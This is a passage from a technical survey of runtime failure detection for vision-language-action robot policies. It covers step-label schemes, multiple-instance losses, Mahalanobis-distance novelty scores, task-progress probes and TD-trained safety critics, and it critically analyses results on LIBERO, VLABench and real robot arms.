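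On LIBERO-X, pre-onset labels are clearly best. For new skills, post-onset labels score below 20%, the most that random alarms can achieve on this metric. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the differences between labeling schemes are smaller than the variation between splits.

Part of the gap comes from the metric, which gives no credit for alarms after the onset. A head trained to recognise failures that have already happened will score badly even if it recognises them well. The table therefore supports using pre-onset labels to predict failures, but it does not show which labels are best for detecting failures that have already happened.

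The labels also don't fully explain VLA-TuG's advantage over *SAFE*. Podolinsky and colleagues retrained *SAFE*'s LSTM on the same features, with its usual trajectory labels, settings tuned for it and a threshold that varies over time. It scored 62.5% on the seen tasks and 30.1% on new skills, while VLA-TuG with the same labels scored only 52.1% and 21.6%. So changing other parts of the training or the threshold can recover a good part of what VLA-TuG loses when it switches to trajectory labels.

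Another weakness of pre-onset labels is that all their positive examples come from before the robot visibly failed, so the head may be learning which tasks tend to fail. If so, the labels' advantage should shrink on unseen tasks. Pre-onset labels led by 18 points on seen tasks, but the lead almost disappeared when Podolinsky and colleagues withheld individual LIBERO-X tasks and kept similar ones in training. Pre-onset labels then scored 40.2%, the onset scheme 39.9% and trajectory labels 38.4%. The advantage persisted on new skills, though, so recognising tasks can't be the full explanation.

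Some types of failure may also be easier to predict than others. In 37% of LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, and the onset came after about six seconds on average. A robot that reaches for the wrong bowl may have been heading there from the first second, in which case the steps before the onset contain evidence of the failure. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 never made this mistake. Its most common failures were getting stuck (about 25%) and knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object (18%), both of which may be harder to foresee.

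### Finding the failure without step labels

Hide-and-Seek, the method of Park and colleagues, uses only the outcome of each rollout as a label, as *SAFE* does, but does not apply that label to every step. It borrows from multiple instance learning, where each label describes a bag of items rather than the individual items. A failed rollout should contain at least one step that looks like failure, while a successful rollout should contain none.

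The first of its two losses compares a failed rollout $f$ with a successful rollout $g$, using only the highest score in each:

$$\ell_{\text{inter}} = \max\!\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{g}\big)$$

The margin $m$ is 1 and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the loss reaches zero only when the failed rollout's highest score is 1 and the successful rollout's scores are all 0. Each update raises the highest score in the failed rollout and lowers the highest score in the successful one. In a successful rollout, the highest-scoring step is often a hesitation or an awkward pose from which the robot recovered. The head therefore learns to give near misses low scores, which is reasonable for predicting task failure but less so for safety.

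The second loss applies within a failed rollout. It takes the step with the largest jump in the score as a stand-in for the onset, and requires the average score from that step on to exceed the earlier average by a margin $m'$:

$$t_{\text{on}} = \arg\max_t\,(s_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad \ell_{\text{intra}} = \max\!\big(0,\; m' - \bar{s}_{\,t \ge t_{\text{on}}} + \bar{s}_{\,t < t_{\text{on}}}\big)$$

For example, suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and it changes the failed rollout's score only at step 4, where the score peaks. The largest jump is at step 3, with an average score of 0.1 before that step and 0.7 from it onward. The difference is 0.6, so with a margin of 0.2 the second loss is already zero.

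The first 50 of 300 training epochs use only the first loss, because the largest jump in the scores is meaningless until the scores are somewhat informative. On LIBERO-10, balanced accuracy without the first loss was 58% with OpenVLA and 60% with π0, not far above guessing. It was 83% and 86% with the first loss alone, and 84% and 89% with both losses.

The head is an LSTM with 256 units, as in *SAFE*. For OpenVLA, its input is the features averaged over all 32 layers, which worked about as well as the best single layer. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, for seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it. The real robot is an xArm 6, which performs four tasks with cubes and four with kitchen objects.

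| Policy and tasks | *SAFE*, LSTM | *SAFE*, MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 67.0 / 68.6 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 77.4 / 60.9 | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 62.9 / 48.4 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 72.3 / 71.4 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 84.6 / 59.5 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

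Hide-and-Seek does best everywhere except on the seen cube tasks. The real-robot tests used only 36 to 40 rollouts per split, with one unseen task in each group, so a few rollouts could noticeably change those figures. An alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a detection here. Failed LIBERO rollouts also run longer than successful ones, so elapsed time may explain some of the accuracy of all three methods there.

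*SAFE*'s LSTM does much worse than its MLP in most of these tests. *SAFE* itself found the two about equal, and Podolinsky and colleagues mostly found the LSTM better at early detection. When results for the same heads vary this much between implementations, it is hard to attribute a gain of a few points to a better loss.

Park and colleagues also trained their own head with the rollout's label on every step, and its balanced accuracy fell by 19 points with both policies. But *SAFE*'s MLP is trained with the same kind of labels, and it trails Hide-and-Seek by only four to five points on the same tasks. As with VLA-TuG, switching to *SAFE*'s labels hurt the new method far more than those labels hurt *SAFE*. When the rest of the training suits them, rollout-level labels seem to reduce performance somewhat, but much less than either ablation suggests.

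The step with the largest jump is a good estimate of the onset. On average, it came 42% of the way through the rollout with OpenVLA and 47% with π0, compared with 40% and 48% for GPT-5.2's labels, though the two could still disagree on individual rollouts. Park and colleagues tested the estimate more directly by using GPT-5.2's onsets in the second loss instead. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points with OpenVLA. With π0, it fell by three points on seen tasks and rose by three on unseen ones. Labelling the onset would therefore add little to this method.

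On average, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the onset of failure, by 2 to 8% of the rollout's length. *SAFE*'s MLP raised its alarms after the onset in three of four tests, in one case by 27%. Hide-and-Seek assumes that each failed rollout has one turning point, after which the score stays high, but a rollout that fails only because the robot works too slowly has no such point.

Ma and colleagues try to use as few human step labels as possible. They first train a head on rough labels computed from the robot's planned actions. One input to these labels is disagreement between consecutive action chunks, so the label goes up if the last chunk planned to move left at this moment and the new one plans to move right. The other two inputs are the average size of all the actions in the chunk and the average size of those the robot carries out. The trained head then scores all the rollouts, and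 people label every step only in those where it is least certain. A final round of training uses these labels.

Ma and colleagues want the rough labels to capture frozen robots as well as erratic ones, but a frozen robot produces small, consistent actions. If all the components of the label have positive weights, a frozen robot gets a low failure label, and the human labels have to correct the error. Freezing and looping are among the most common failures on LIBERO-10, so this may affect many rollouts.

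Ma and colleagues report that their method detects failures better than earlier methods with three policies on LIBERO-10. When Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper, its early-detection area on seen LIBERO-X tasks was only 26 to 30%. The score is low partly because these labels train the head not to signal failure until the robot has gone wrong.

Rajaprakash and colleagues keep *SAFE*'s labels but add training rollouts in which they placed distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction. They run the policy again each time, so the new rollouts have their own actions and outcomes. With π0-FAST on a real arm, the extra data raised their version of ROC-AUC from 55 to 66%, but with π0 it stayed at 26%. These numbers aren't comparable with ordinary ROC-AUCs, because they compute the area from only nine threshold settings and a detector that always raises the alarm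 scores zero.

### Naming the failure

Choosing a remedy requires knowing what is going wrong, so VLA-TuG has three outputs. Its LSTM summarises the rollout so far in 256 numbers, and three small networks read this summary. One outputs the failure score and another a probability for each of ten failure types:

- acting on the wrong object
- taking the right object to the wrong place
- failing to grasp
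- knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object
- placing or inserting an object badly
- failing to open or close something
- pressing a button or knob without effect
- getting stuck
- running out of time
- anything else

The third output should match a short description of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors, converts each description into a vector, which Podolinsky and colleagues compress to 64 numbers. During training, the output has to be closer to the vector for the current description than to those for other descriptions. The total loss is the plain sum of the three parts:

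$$L = L_{\text{score}} + L_{\text{type}} + L_{\text{CLIP}}$$

Adding outputs for actions and failure types did not consistently improve the failure score. On new LIBERO-X skills, the early-detection area was 39.0% with both extra outputs and 43.6% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. The text descriptions changed the accuracy of the predicted failure type by less than a point on average, while training the type and the failure score together raised it by three to four points.

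VLA-TuG's predictions of the failure type are better than guessing but not reliable. Podolinsky and colleagues merged rare types, leaving seven on LIBERO-X and five on the real robot, and averaged the accuracy over types. Always naming the most common type would therefore score 14% on LIBERO-X and 20% on the real robot. At the first alarm, VLA-TuG scored 34 to 36% on seen LIBERO-X tasks and 20 to 23% on unseen ones, or 26% where similar tasks remained in training. On the real robot, it scored 54% on seen tasks and 22% on unseen ones, the latter barely above the 20% baseline.

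The correct failure type was among the detector's top three guesses in 56 to 60% of cases on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, compared with 43% for random guesses. Averaging over failure types makes a system that always guesses the most common type look less accurate than it would be in practice. On the real robot, 57% of all failures were failed grasps, so such a system would be right most of the time.

Early alarms make the failure type harder to identify. On LIBERO-X, the version of VLA-TuG with trajectory labels raised fewer alarms in time, but at its first alarm it identified the failure type correctly in 37 to 40% of cases on seen tasks and 26 to 30% on unseen ones. That version also learned failure types from steps after the mistake, when, for example, a dropped object is already on the table.

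### Errors in labels from a VLM

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial VLM from Google, generates all the onsets, failure types and descriptions for VLA-TuG. It first processes a video of each failed rollout and outputs a failure type and a rough onset. It then processes a slowed-down clip around that time and selects a single frame as the onset. In a third pass, it describes the robot's action in every three-second window.

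Even people find it hard to say when a failure begins. *SAFE*'s annotators, who marked onsets only for evaluation, found the onset clear when the robot broke something. It was less clear when the robot froze or missed a grasp, because it might start moving again or succeed on the next try. In those cases, they marked the onset a few seconds after the robot got stuck, or after several missed grasps.

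Park and colleagues checked the failure onsets marked by GPT-5.2 by showing 76 failed rollouts to four machine-learning researchers, who agreed with 91% of the marked times. The raters saw GPT-5.2's answer and could overlook small offsets, which makes agreement more likely than if they had marked the onsets themselves. Park and colleagues used these labels only for analysis, so errors in them could not affect the main version of Hide-and-Seek.

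Errors in Gemini's onset labels would affect both the training and the evaluation of VLA-TuG. If Gemini tended to mark the onset a second late, two or three steps after each mistake would count as steps before it, because the policy runs every 0.4 seconds on LIBERO-X. The head would partly learn to recognise mistakes that have already happened, such as a fallen cup. The evaluation uses the same labels, so it would count the resulting late alarms as early ones and overstate the detector's performance. If Gemini marked the onset too early, training would lose the last moments before the mistake, which are probably the most informative, and the evaluation would reject some alarms that came in time.

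Podolinsky and colleagues report no human check of Gemini's labels, but they did test how much the onset times affect evaluation. They moved every onset two seconds later without retraining. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points and *SAFE*'s LSTM gained 3.5 to 4.0, and VLA-TuG's rank among the methods stayed the same. On the real robot, where VLA-TuG led by less than a point, a one-second shift put *SAFE*'s LSTM ahead. They shifted all onsets equally and only for evaluation, so the effect of irregular errors in the training labels remains unknown.

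Labeling errors would matter most for rare failure types. Failed button presses make up only 1.5% of the 1,258 LIBERO-X failures, about 19 rollouts, so a few mistakes by Gemini could change what the head learns about them. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek avoid these problems because they train only on the final outcome, which in simulation the simulator determines by checking whether the goal was met.

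## Detecting failure without examples of failure

Even a detector that learns only from final outcomes needs failed rollouts. These are easy to collect in simulation, but on a real robot someone has to reset the scene after every failure, and some failures break things. *SAFE*'s real-robot data include 390 failed attempts. A head trained on such data may also miss kinds of failure that the data don't include. Successful examples are much easier to get, because most developers have already fine-tuned their policy on demonstrations of the task.

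Some detectors learn only what normal execution looks like and raise an alarm when a rollout departs from it. They can define "normal" as a region of feature space or as an expected rate of task progress.

### Distance from the training data

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy's current features are from those it produces on its own fine-tuning data. The features come from the last layer of the action expert, which outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers for each action in the chunk. That makes 20 vectors for π0.5 and 30 for X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

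Flow matching starts from random noise, which also affects the features, so two queries with identical images give different vectors. A detector would have to accept all this variation as normal and could therefore miss a real change in the scene.

Feeding the expert the same half-finished chunk every time would remove the variation but cause another problem. Midway through denoising, a chunk that reaches left is plausible when the cup is on the left and out of place when it is on the right, so a fixed chunk would make some ordinary observations look strange. Only at the first step does the input have the same distribution for every observation, namely pure noise. Seligmann and colleagues therefore draw one noise sample $\epsilon^*$, keep it for good, and read the features at that step:

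$$f^*(o) = f(o,\; \tau = 0,\; A^0 = \epsilon^*)$$

This takes one extra pass through the action expert, and that pass can run alongside normal action generation. With π0.5, the whole monitor lengthens a policy call from 77 to 78 milliseconds. Generating the real actions from $\epsilon^*$ would avoid the extra pass, but the policy would lose the randomness that lets it choose between several good ways of doing a task.

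Next, they run the fine-tuning data through the policy and compute a mean $\mu_s$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ for each position $s$ in the chunk. This takes about an hour for one task with 100 demonstrations. At run time, the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions:

$$d_s(o) = \big(f^*(o)_s - \mu_s\big)^{\top} (\Sigma_s + \lambda I)^{-1} \big(f^*(o)_s - \mu_s\big), \qquad \text{score}(o) = \max_s d_s(o)$$

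The constant $\lambda$ is one millionth and only ensures that the matrix has an inverse. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training vectors vary along it, so a small step in a direction where they hardly vary counts as a large distance.

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers and that the training data consist of (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean is (0, 0), and

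$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d(x, y) = \frac{5x^2 - 8xy + 5y^2}{9}.$$

The training vector (3, 3) is 4.2 from the mean in ordinary distance and has a score of (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. A new vector (2, −2) is closer to the mean, at 2.8, but has a higher score of (20 + 32 + 20)/9 = 8. Its score is higher because the two numbers mostly rise and fall together in the training data, while in the new vector one is above its mean and the other is below. If two other positions in the chunk had scores of 2 and 3, the overall score would still be 8 because it is the highest score at any position.

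Seligmann and colleagues compare detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are real over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score the failure rate, which averaged 53% for X-VLA and 43% for π0.5 on their six real-robot tasks. The Mahalanobis distance scored 91% for X-VLA and 72% for π0.5. Pooling all positions into one mean and one covariance matrix lowered X-VLA's score to 74%. They suspect this is because actions further in the future are harder to predict and need different features.

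Two more elaborate models of normality did no better on average and took more than twice as long to prepare. The first, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights. The copy is accurate only on inputs like those in its training data, so its error measures novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines RND with a measure of how widely sampled action chunks vary in a detector called FIPER. The second, logpZO, learns to turn noise into normal feature vectors, then runs the process backwards, which maps unusual vectors far from zero. On the same features, RND scored 92% with X-VLA and 73% with π0.5, while logpZO scored 90% and 76%. Using fixed noise mattered more than the choice of method. When RND instead received features with random noise from all denoising steps, its score with π0.5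 fell from 73% to 49%, barely above guessing.

These tests favour a novelty detector. For each task, Seligmann and colleagues combined ordinary starting layouts with unusual ones, such as extra blocks or cups outside the usual area, and the policies failed mostly on the unusual ones. A detector that only recognised unusual layouts would have scored well.

Results also depend heavily on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks, thresholding the distance at a preset value detected every X-VLA failure in all four task suites, but only 20 to 44% of π0.5 failures. The method offers no way to predict this gap, so anyone who adopts it would have to test it on their own policy.

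The distance stays low if the robot confidently stops or ignores the instruction in a familiar scene. VLA-FAIL adds a second score that measures disagreement between consecutive action chunks, and raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. The second score works better than the distance on some tasks and worse on others. Neither score detects a failure with ordinary features and consistent actions.

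### Falling behind schedule

A robot that hovers over a bowl may produce perfectly ordinary features at every moment. What is abnormal is that they do not change. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, detect this with the same kind of linear probe that they used to study task progress in π0.5. They fit it on successful demonstrations alone and compare its reading $\hat\tau_t$, the fraction of the task remaining, with the fraction that should remain at time $t$ if the task takes as long as the average demonstration, $\mu$:

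$$s_t = \hat\tau_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big), \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \delta$$

If demonstrations last 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A reading of 75% remaining gives a score of 0.35. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which never triggers the alarm.

The same score equals $t/\mu - (1 - \hat\tau_t)$, the share of the usual time that has passed minus the share of the task that seems done. If the probe's reading is at most 1, the score cannot exceed $t/\mu$. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, even a robot that never moves cannot trigger the alarm in the first 30% of the usual duration. A robot that works correctly but slowly will eventually trigger the alarm.

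Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the alarm on six VLABench tasks. They trained the probe on 50 demonstrations of each task and used 600 rollouts for testing, half of them failures. The ROC-AUC was 91%, compared with 93% for *SAFE*'s MLP, which was also trained on 300 failed rollouts. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successes, the probe had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. *SAFE*'s LSTM had caught 11%, 37% and 72% by the same points.

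The score's built-in dependence on elapsed time may account for some of this accuracy, since Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report cutting rollouts to equal length. But it can't explain all of it, because the result depended on which model supplied the features. In a separate comparison with the same procedure, accuracy was 93% with features from π0.5, 88% with features from PaliGemma (the VLM inside π0.5), and 61% with features from the robot-video model Robometer.

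The reading should stall when the robot freezes, loops or repeatedly misses a grasp, because the scene keeps resembling an earlier stage of the task. It should also stall when the robot drops an object and goes back for it. It will probably not stall when the robot fetches the wrong object on time, and the first-layer probe missed this kind of failure in the earlier experiments with swapped instructions. It will probably not stall either when the robot knocks over a glass but still completes the task. Other failures might or might not stall the reading. In one of *SAFE*'s examples, OpenVLA misses a grasp and carries on to the placing motion with an empty gripper. The reading would show progress if the probe relies on the arm's position, but not if it relies on the object's position.

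Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran six tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 rollouts per task. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in per cent, for distinguishing moments after failure onset from normal ones. logpZO again takes π0.5's features as input.

| Task | Probe, seen | Probe, unseen | logpZO, seen | logpZO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 87 | 87 | 47 | 48 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 80 | 75 | 94 | 80 |
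| Lift one of two stacked spoons | 81 | 84 | 79 | 77 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 92 | 94 | 90 | 83 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 66 | 60 | 72 | 50 |
| Pour coffee beans | 26 | 84 | 74 | 75 |
| Mean of the six | 72 | 81 | 76 | 69 |

For seen tasks, the paper reports averages of 78% for the probe and 69% for logpZO. However, averaging the individual task scores gives 72% for the probe and 76% for logpZO, which puts the probe behind.

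The 26% for pouring beans is far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans occupy so little of the image that π0.5's features hardly change. That is reasonable, since a spill doesn't delay the pouring. But the features evidently contained some sign of failure, because logpZO reached 74% on the same task using features from the same policy, and the probe itself reached 84% when its training data excluded the task. With only ten failures per task, the swing from 26 to 84% may be mostly chance.

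### A new scene is not a failing one

The main objection to novelty detection is that a policy may succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *SAFE* argues that treating every such situation as a failure is too restrictive for a general-purpose policy, which is meant to handle tasks and places outside its training data.

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks after changing the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or robot's starting position. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 attempts, so a perfect novelty detector would have raised 1,400 alarms, 54% of them false. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for new layouts to 77.5% for new camera positions. A classifier given only the type of change predicted the outcome with a ROC-AUC of 67%. After 60 actions, a classifier that also used the robot's movements and the policy's features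 reached 85%, but it needed failed rollouts for training.

Novelty still carries some information about risk. Zhu and colleagues' classifier for altered scenes detected every camera change, the most harmful kind, but only 61% of layout changes, the least harmful. A change that barely registers in the policy's features may also have little effect on its behaviour.

Failures also occur in familiar scenes. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images. It failed in 83 when a black rectangle covered part of the image, and in none when the colours were shifted. It is odd that shifting the colours improved the policy's performance, so the last figure should be checked before anyone relies on it.

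A detector that runs throughout the rollout can catch some of the failures that start from familiar scenes, because a mistake often leads to an unfamiliar situation. For example, when π0-FAST's arm drifts out of the camera's view, the failure makes the features unusual. But a new tablecloth can also raise the score, so a high score alone doesn't show that the robot is in trouble.

*SAFE* tested several distance and density methods on tasks that the detectors had not trained on. The table shows the average ROC-AUC over four simulated set-ups and the ROC-AUC on the real robot, both in per cent.

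| Method | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real robot, seen | Real robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| *SAFE*'s MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |

At first sight this confirms the argument, but none of these methods is a pure novelty detector here. *SAFE* gave each of them the failed rollouts as well and used the difference between two distances as the score:

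$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{success}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{failure}})$$

If a vector from a new task is 10 units from the successes and 9 from the failures, a pure novelty detector would output 10 and probably raise an alarm, whereas this score subtracts the second distance from the first and outputs only 1. The subtraction cancels much of the novelty effect raised in the objection. The table therefore compares two ways of using failure data, and shows that a trained head usually transfers better than a distance-based score.

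That advantage varies across models and benchmarks. On unseen LIBERO tasks, the Mahalanobis distance scored 84% with π0-FAST and 74% with π0, slightly above *SAFE*'s MLP in both cases. Its average is low because of its results with OpenVLA and on SimplerEnv, where it scored 53% with a standard deviation of 32 points between task splits. On the real robot, the Mahalanobis distance scored 22 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, and *SAFE*'s MLP scored 23 points lower.

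The VLABench experiments are a fairer test because Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the novelty detectors on successes only. They withheld three of the six tasks at a time, in all 20 combinations. The table gives the ROC-AUC in per cent for whole rollouts.

| Monitor | Trained on failures? | All tasks seen | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO on π0.5's features | no | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| RND on camera images | no | 87.4 | 66.1 |
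| Variation among sampled actions | no | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Progress probe | no | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| *SAFE*'s MLP | yes | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| *SAFE*'s LSTM | yes | 92.3 | 85.9 |

Both novelty detectors lost more than 20 points on unseen tasks, which is largely consistent with *SAFE*'s argument. The progress probe lost only one point, even though it had never trained on a failure either. The large drops therefore come from defining normal by where the old tasks happened to lie in feature space, not from the lack of failed examples. Progress transfers better because being halfway through a task means roughly the same thing in most tasks.

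"Unseen" is a weak test here, because π0.5 itself had trained on all six tasks. The alarm rule also compares the probe's reading with the task's average duration, which is unavailable for a task that nobody has demonstrated.

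## Safety critics built on pretrained features

*SAFE*'s MLP outputs a running total and the Mahalanobis method outputs a distance, neither of which is the probability that the robot will fail. A head can learn that probability directly, in which case it estimates a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts the outcome if a policy continues from a given state. Safety critics are value functions that predict harm, and some estimate whether any policy could still avoid it.

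### The chance of failure from here

A robot is about to pick up a cup. With its current policy, it gets a good grasp 70% of the time and then fails the task with a probability of 0.1. The other 30% of the time it gets a bad grasp and fails with a probability of 0.9. Before the grasp, the probability of failure is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34.$$

The same reasoning works at every step. If $q^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, it equals the average of that probability at the next state:

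$$q^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\,\big]$$

At the end of the rollout, $q^\pi$ is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it.

This probability is specific to one policy, so it changes if engineers retrain the robot to grasp better. When different situations produce the same features, a head can at best output the average probability across those situations.

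*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value function is the best predictor of the outcome as measured by the Brier score, a common measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the example, the best prediction before the grasp is 0.34, with an expected Brier score of 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.22. After the grasp, the best prediction is 0.1 or 0.9, and the expected score drops to 0.09.

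### Learning from the next prediction

*SAFE*'s LSTM learns from the final outcome at every step. Temporal-difference (TD) training uses the outcome only at the last step $T$. At every earlier step, the target is the head's own prediction one step later:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \big(f(h_t) - f^-(h_{t+1})\big)^2 & t < T \\ \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2 & t = T \end{cases}$$

$h_t$ is the information available at step $t$, $y$ is the outcome, and $f^-$ is an older copy of the head $f$. The training program refreshes the copy only occasionally so that the targets do not shift with every update to $f$.

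Suppose 100 training rollouts include a bad grasp, and 90 of them fail. In one of the 100, the cup started on its side, and that attempt succeeded. A head trained on outcomes learns that a cup on its side has a failure probability of 0, while a head trained with TD learns a probability of about 0.9, because the cup on its side was followed by a bad grasp and 90% of rollouts with a bad grasp fail. The TD estimate is better if only the grasp affects what happens from then on. It is worse if a cup that started on its side is easier to carry and the later features don't show how it started.

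Francis-Meretzki and colleagues retrained *SAFE*'s two heads this way on rollouts from four policies, including UniVLA, which, like π0-FAST, outputs FAST tokens. For a fair comparison, they first replaced the MLP's running total with an ordinary probability. The table shows results on unseen tasks, averaged over 21 splits, with outcome training before the arrow and TD training after it. WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

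| Policy and tasks | LSTM, Brier score | LSTM, ROC-AUC (%) | MLP, Brier score | MLP, ROC-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 → 0.218 | 69 → 65 | 0.231 → 0.229 | 65 → 60 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 → 0.153 | 70 → 71 | 0.164 → 0.169 | 71 → 71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 → 0.100 | 68 → 64 | 0.158 → 0.131 | 70 → 67 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 → 0.163 | 86 → 85 | 0.162 → 0.150 | 86 → 84 |
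| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 → 0.215 | 57 → 68 | 0.248 → 0.229 | 59 → 51 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 → 0.097 | 65 → 83 | 0.137 → 0.128 | 81 → 72 |

TD training improved the Brier score in five of six tests with each head, but it did not reliably improve the ranking of failures above successes. The LSTM's ROC-AUC rose in three tests and fell in three, and the MLP's fell in all six, though sometimes by less than a point. A head can improve its Brier score without ranking failures better, just by becoming less overconfident. On the Franka arm, where half the rollouts failed, the LSTM trained on outcomes had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 a head would get by always outputting 50%.

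TD training helped more consistently when heads received only the policy's token probabilities, improving both metrics in all five tests. With OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO tasks, such a head reached a ROC-AUC of 73%, higher than any head that used the policy's features.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) re-ran the TD versions of *SAFE*'s heads as baselines for its own detector, which reads only the robot's planned actions. It measured ROC-AUC over the first quarter of each rollout, where a better estimate of the future should help most. On unseen tasks, TD training raised the LSTM's score by two to five points in three of four tests and lowered it by 11 in the other, with π0.5 on RoboCasa. The MLP gained two to three points in two tests, lost less than one in another, and dropped from 68 to 53% with OpenVLA. Averaged over the four tests, TD training left the LSTM's score unchanged and lowered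 the MLP's. It seems useful for getting calibrated probabilities, but not for detecting more failures.

A value function can also compare actions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten candidate actions from OpenVLA, simulated one step ahead for each, and carried out the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the success rate reached 55% with the TD-trained head and 50% with one trained on outcomes, both higher than OpenVLA alone. The method needs a simulator to predict the result of each action, and a real robot doesn't have one.

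### From failure to harm

Safety critics were used in reinforcement learning before anyone attached prediction heads to VLAs. A robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and the critic was meant to rule out the dangerous ones. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained a critic to estimate the probability of future failure from a state and an action, then limited later policies to actions with a low estimate. *Recovery RL* (2020) first used existing data to learn where constraint violations tend to happen. It then used two policies, one that performed the task and one that took over and guided the robot back to safety when a violation became likely.

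A high probability of failure can have two causes. The policy may be about to make a mistake that a better policy would avoid, or it may already be too late for any policy. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, separates the two cases. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance, which is negative when the robot violates the constraint. The value of a state is the worst margin on the way ahead under the best possible policy:

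$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

If $V(s)$ is negative, no policy can avoid a violation. This value has its own Bellman equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in the form

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The worst moment ahead is either now or somewhere after the best next action.

For example, a robot driving towards a wall might have a margin of 40 cm at point A, where it can still stop. At point B the margin is 10 cm, but the robot is moving too fast to stop, so every action leads to C, where it has hit the wall and the margin is −5 cm. Then $V(C) = -5$, $V(B) = \min\{10, -5\} = -5$, and $V(A) = 40$, because the robot can stay at A. If the current policy brakes in only one of ten attempts, a failure predictor should output 0.9 at A, although A is safe for a policy that brakes. At B the predictor should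 output 1, which agrees with the negative $V(B)$, because no policy can avoid the collision.

A critic can't learn $V$ from this equation as it stands. Since stopping keeps the robot at A, the equation there reads $V(A) = \min\{40, \max\{V(A), -5\}\}$, and every number from −5 to 40 satisfies it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the usual remedy to Fisac and colleagues' work of 2019, which added a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. For a critic that takes both a state and an action, the discounted equation is

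$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the safety Bellman operator. Applying it repeatedly brings any starting guess closer to a single solution, whose value at A is 40. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

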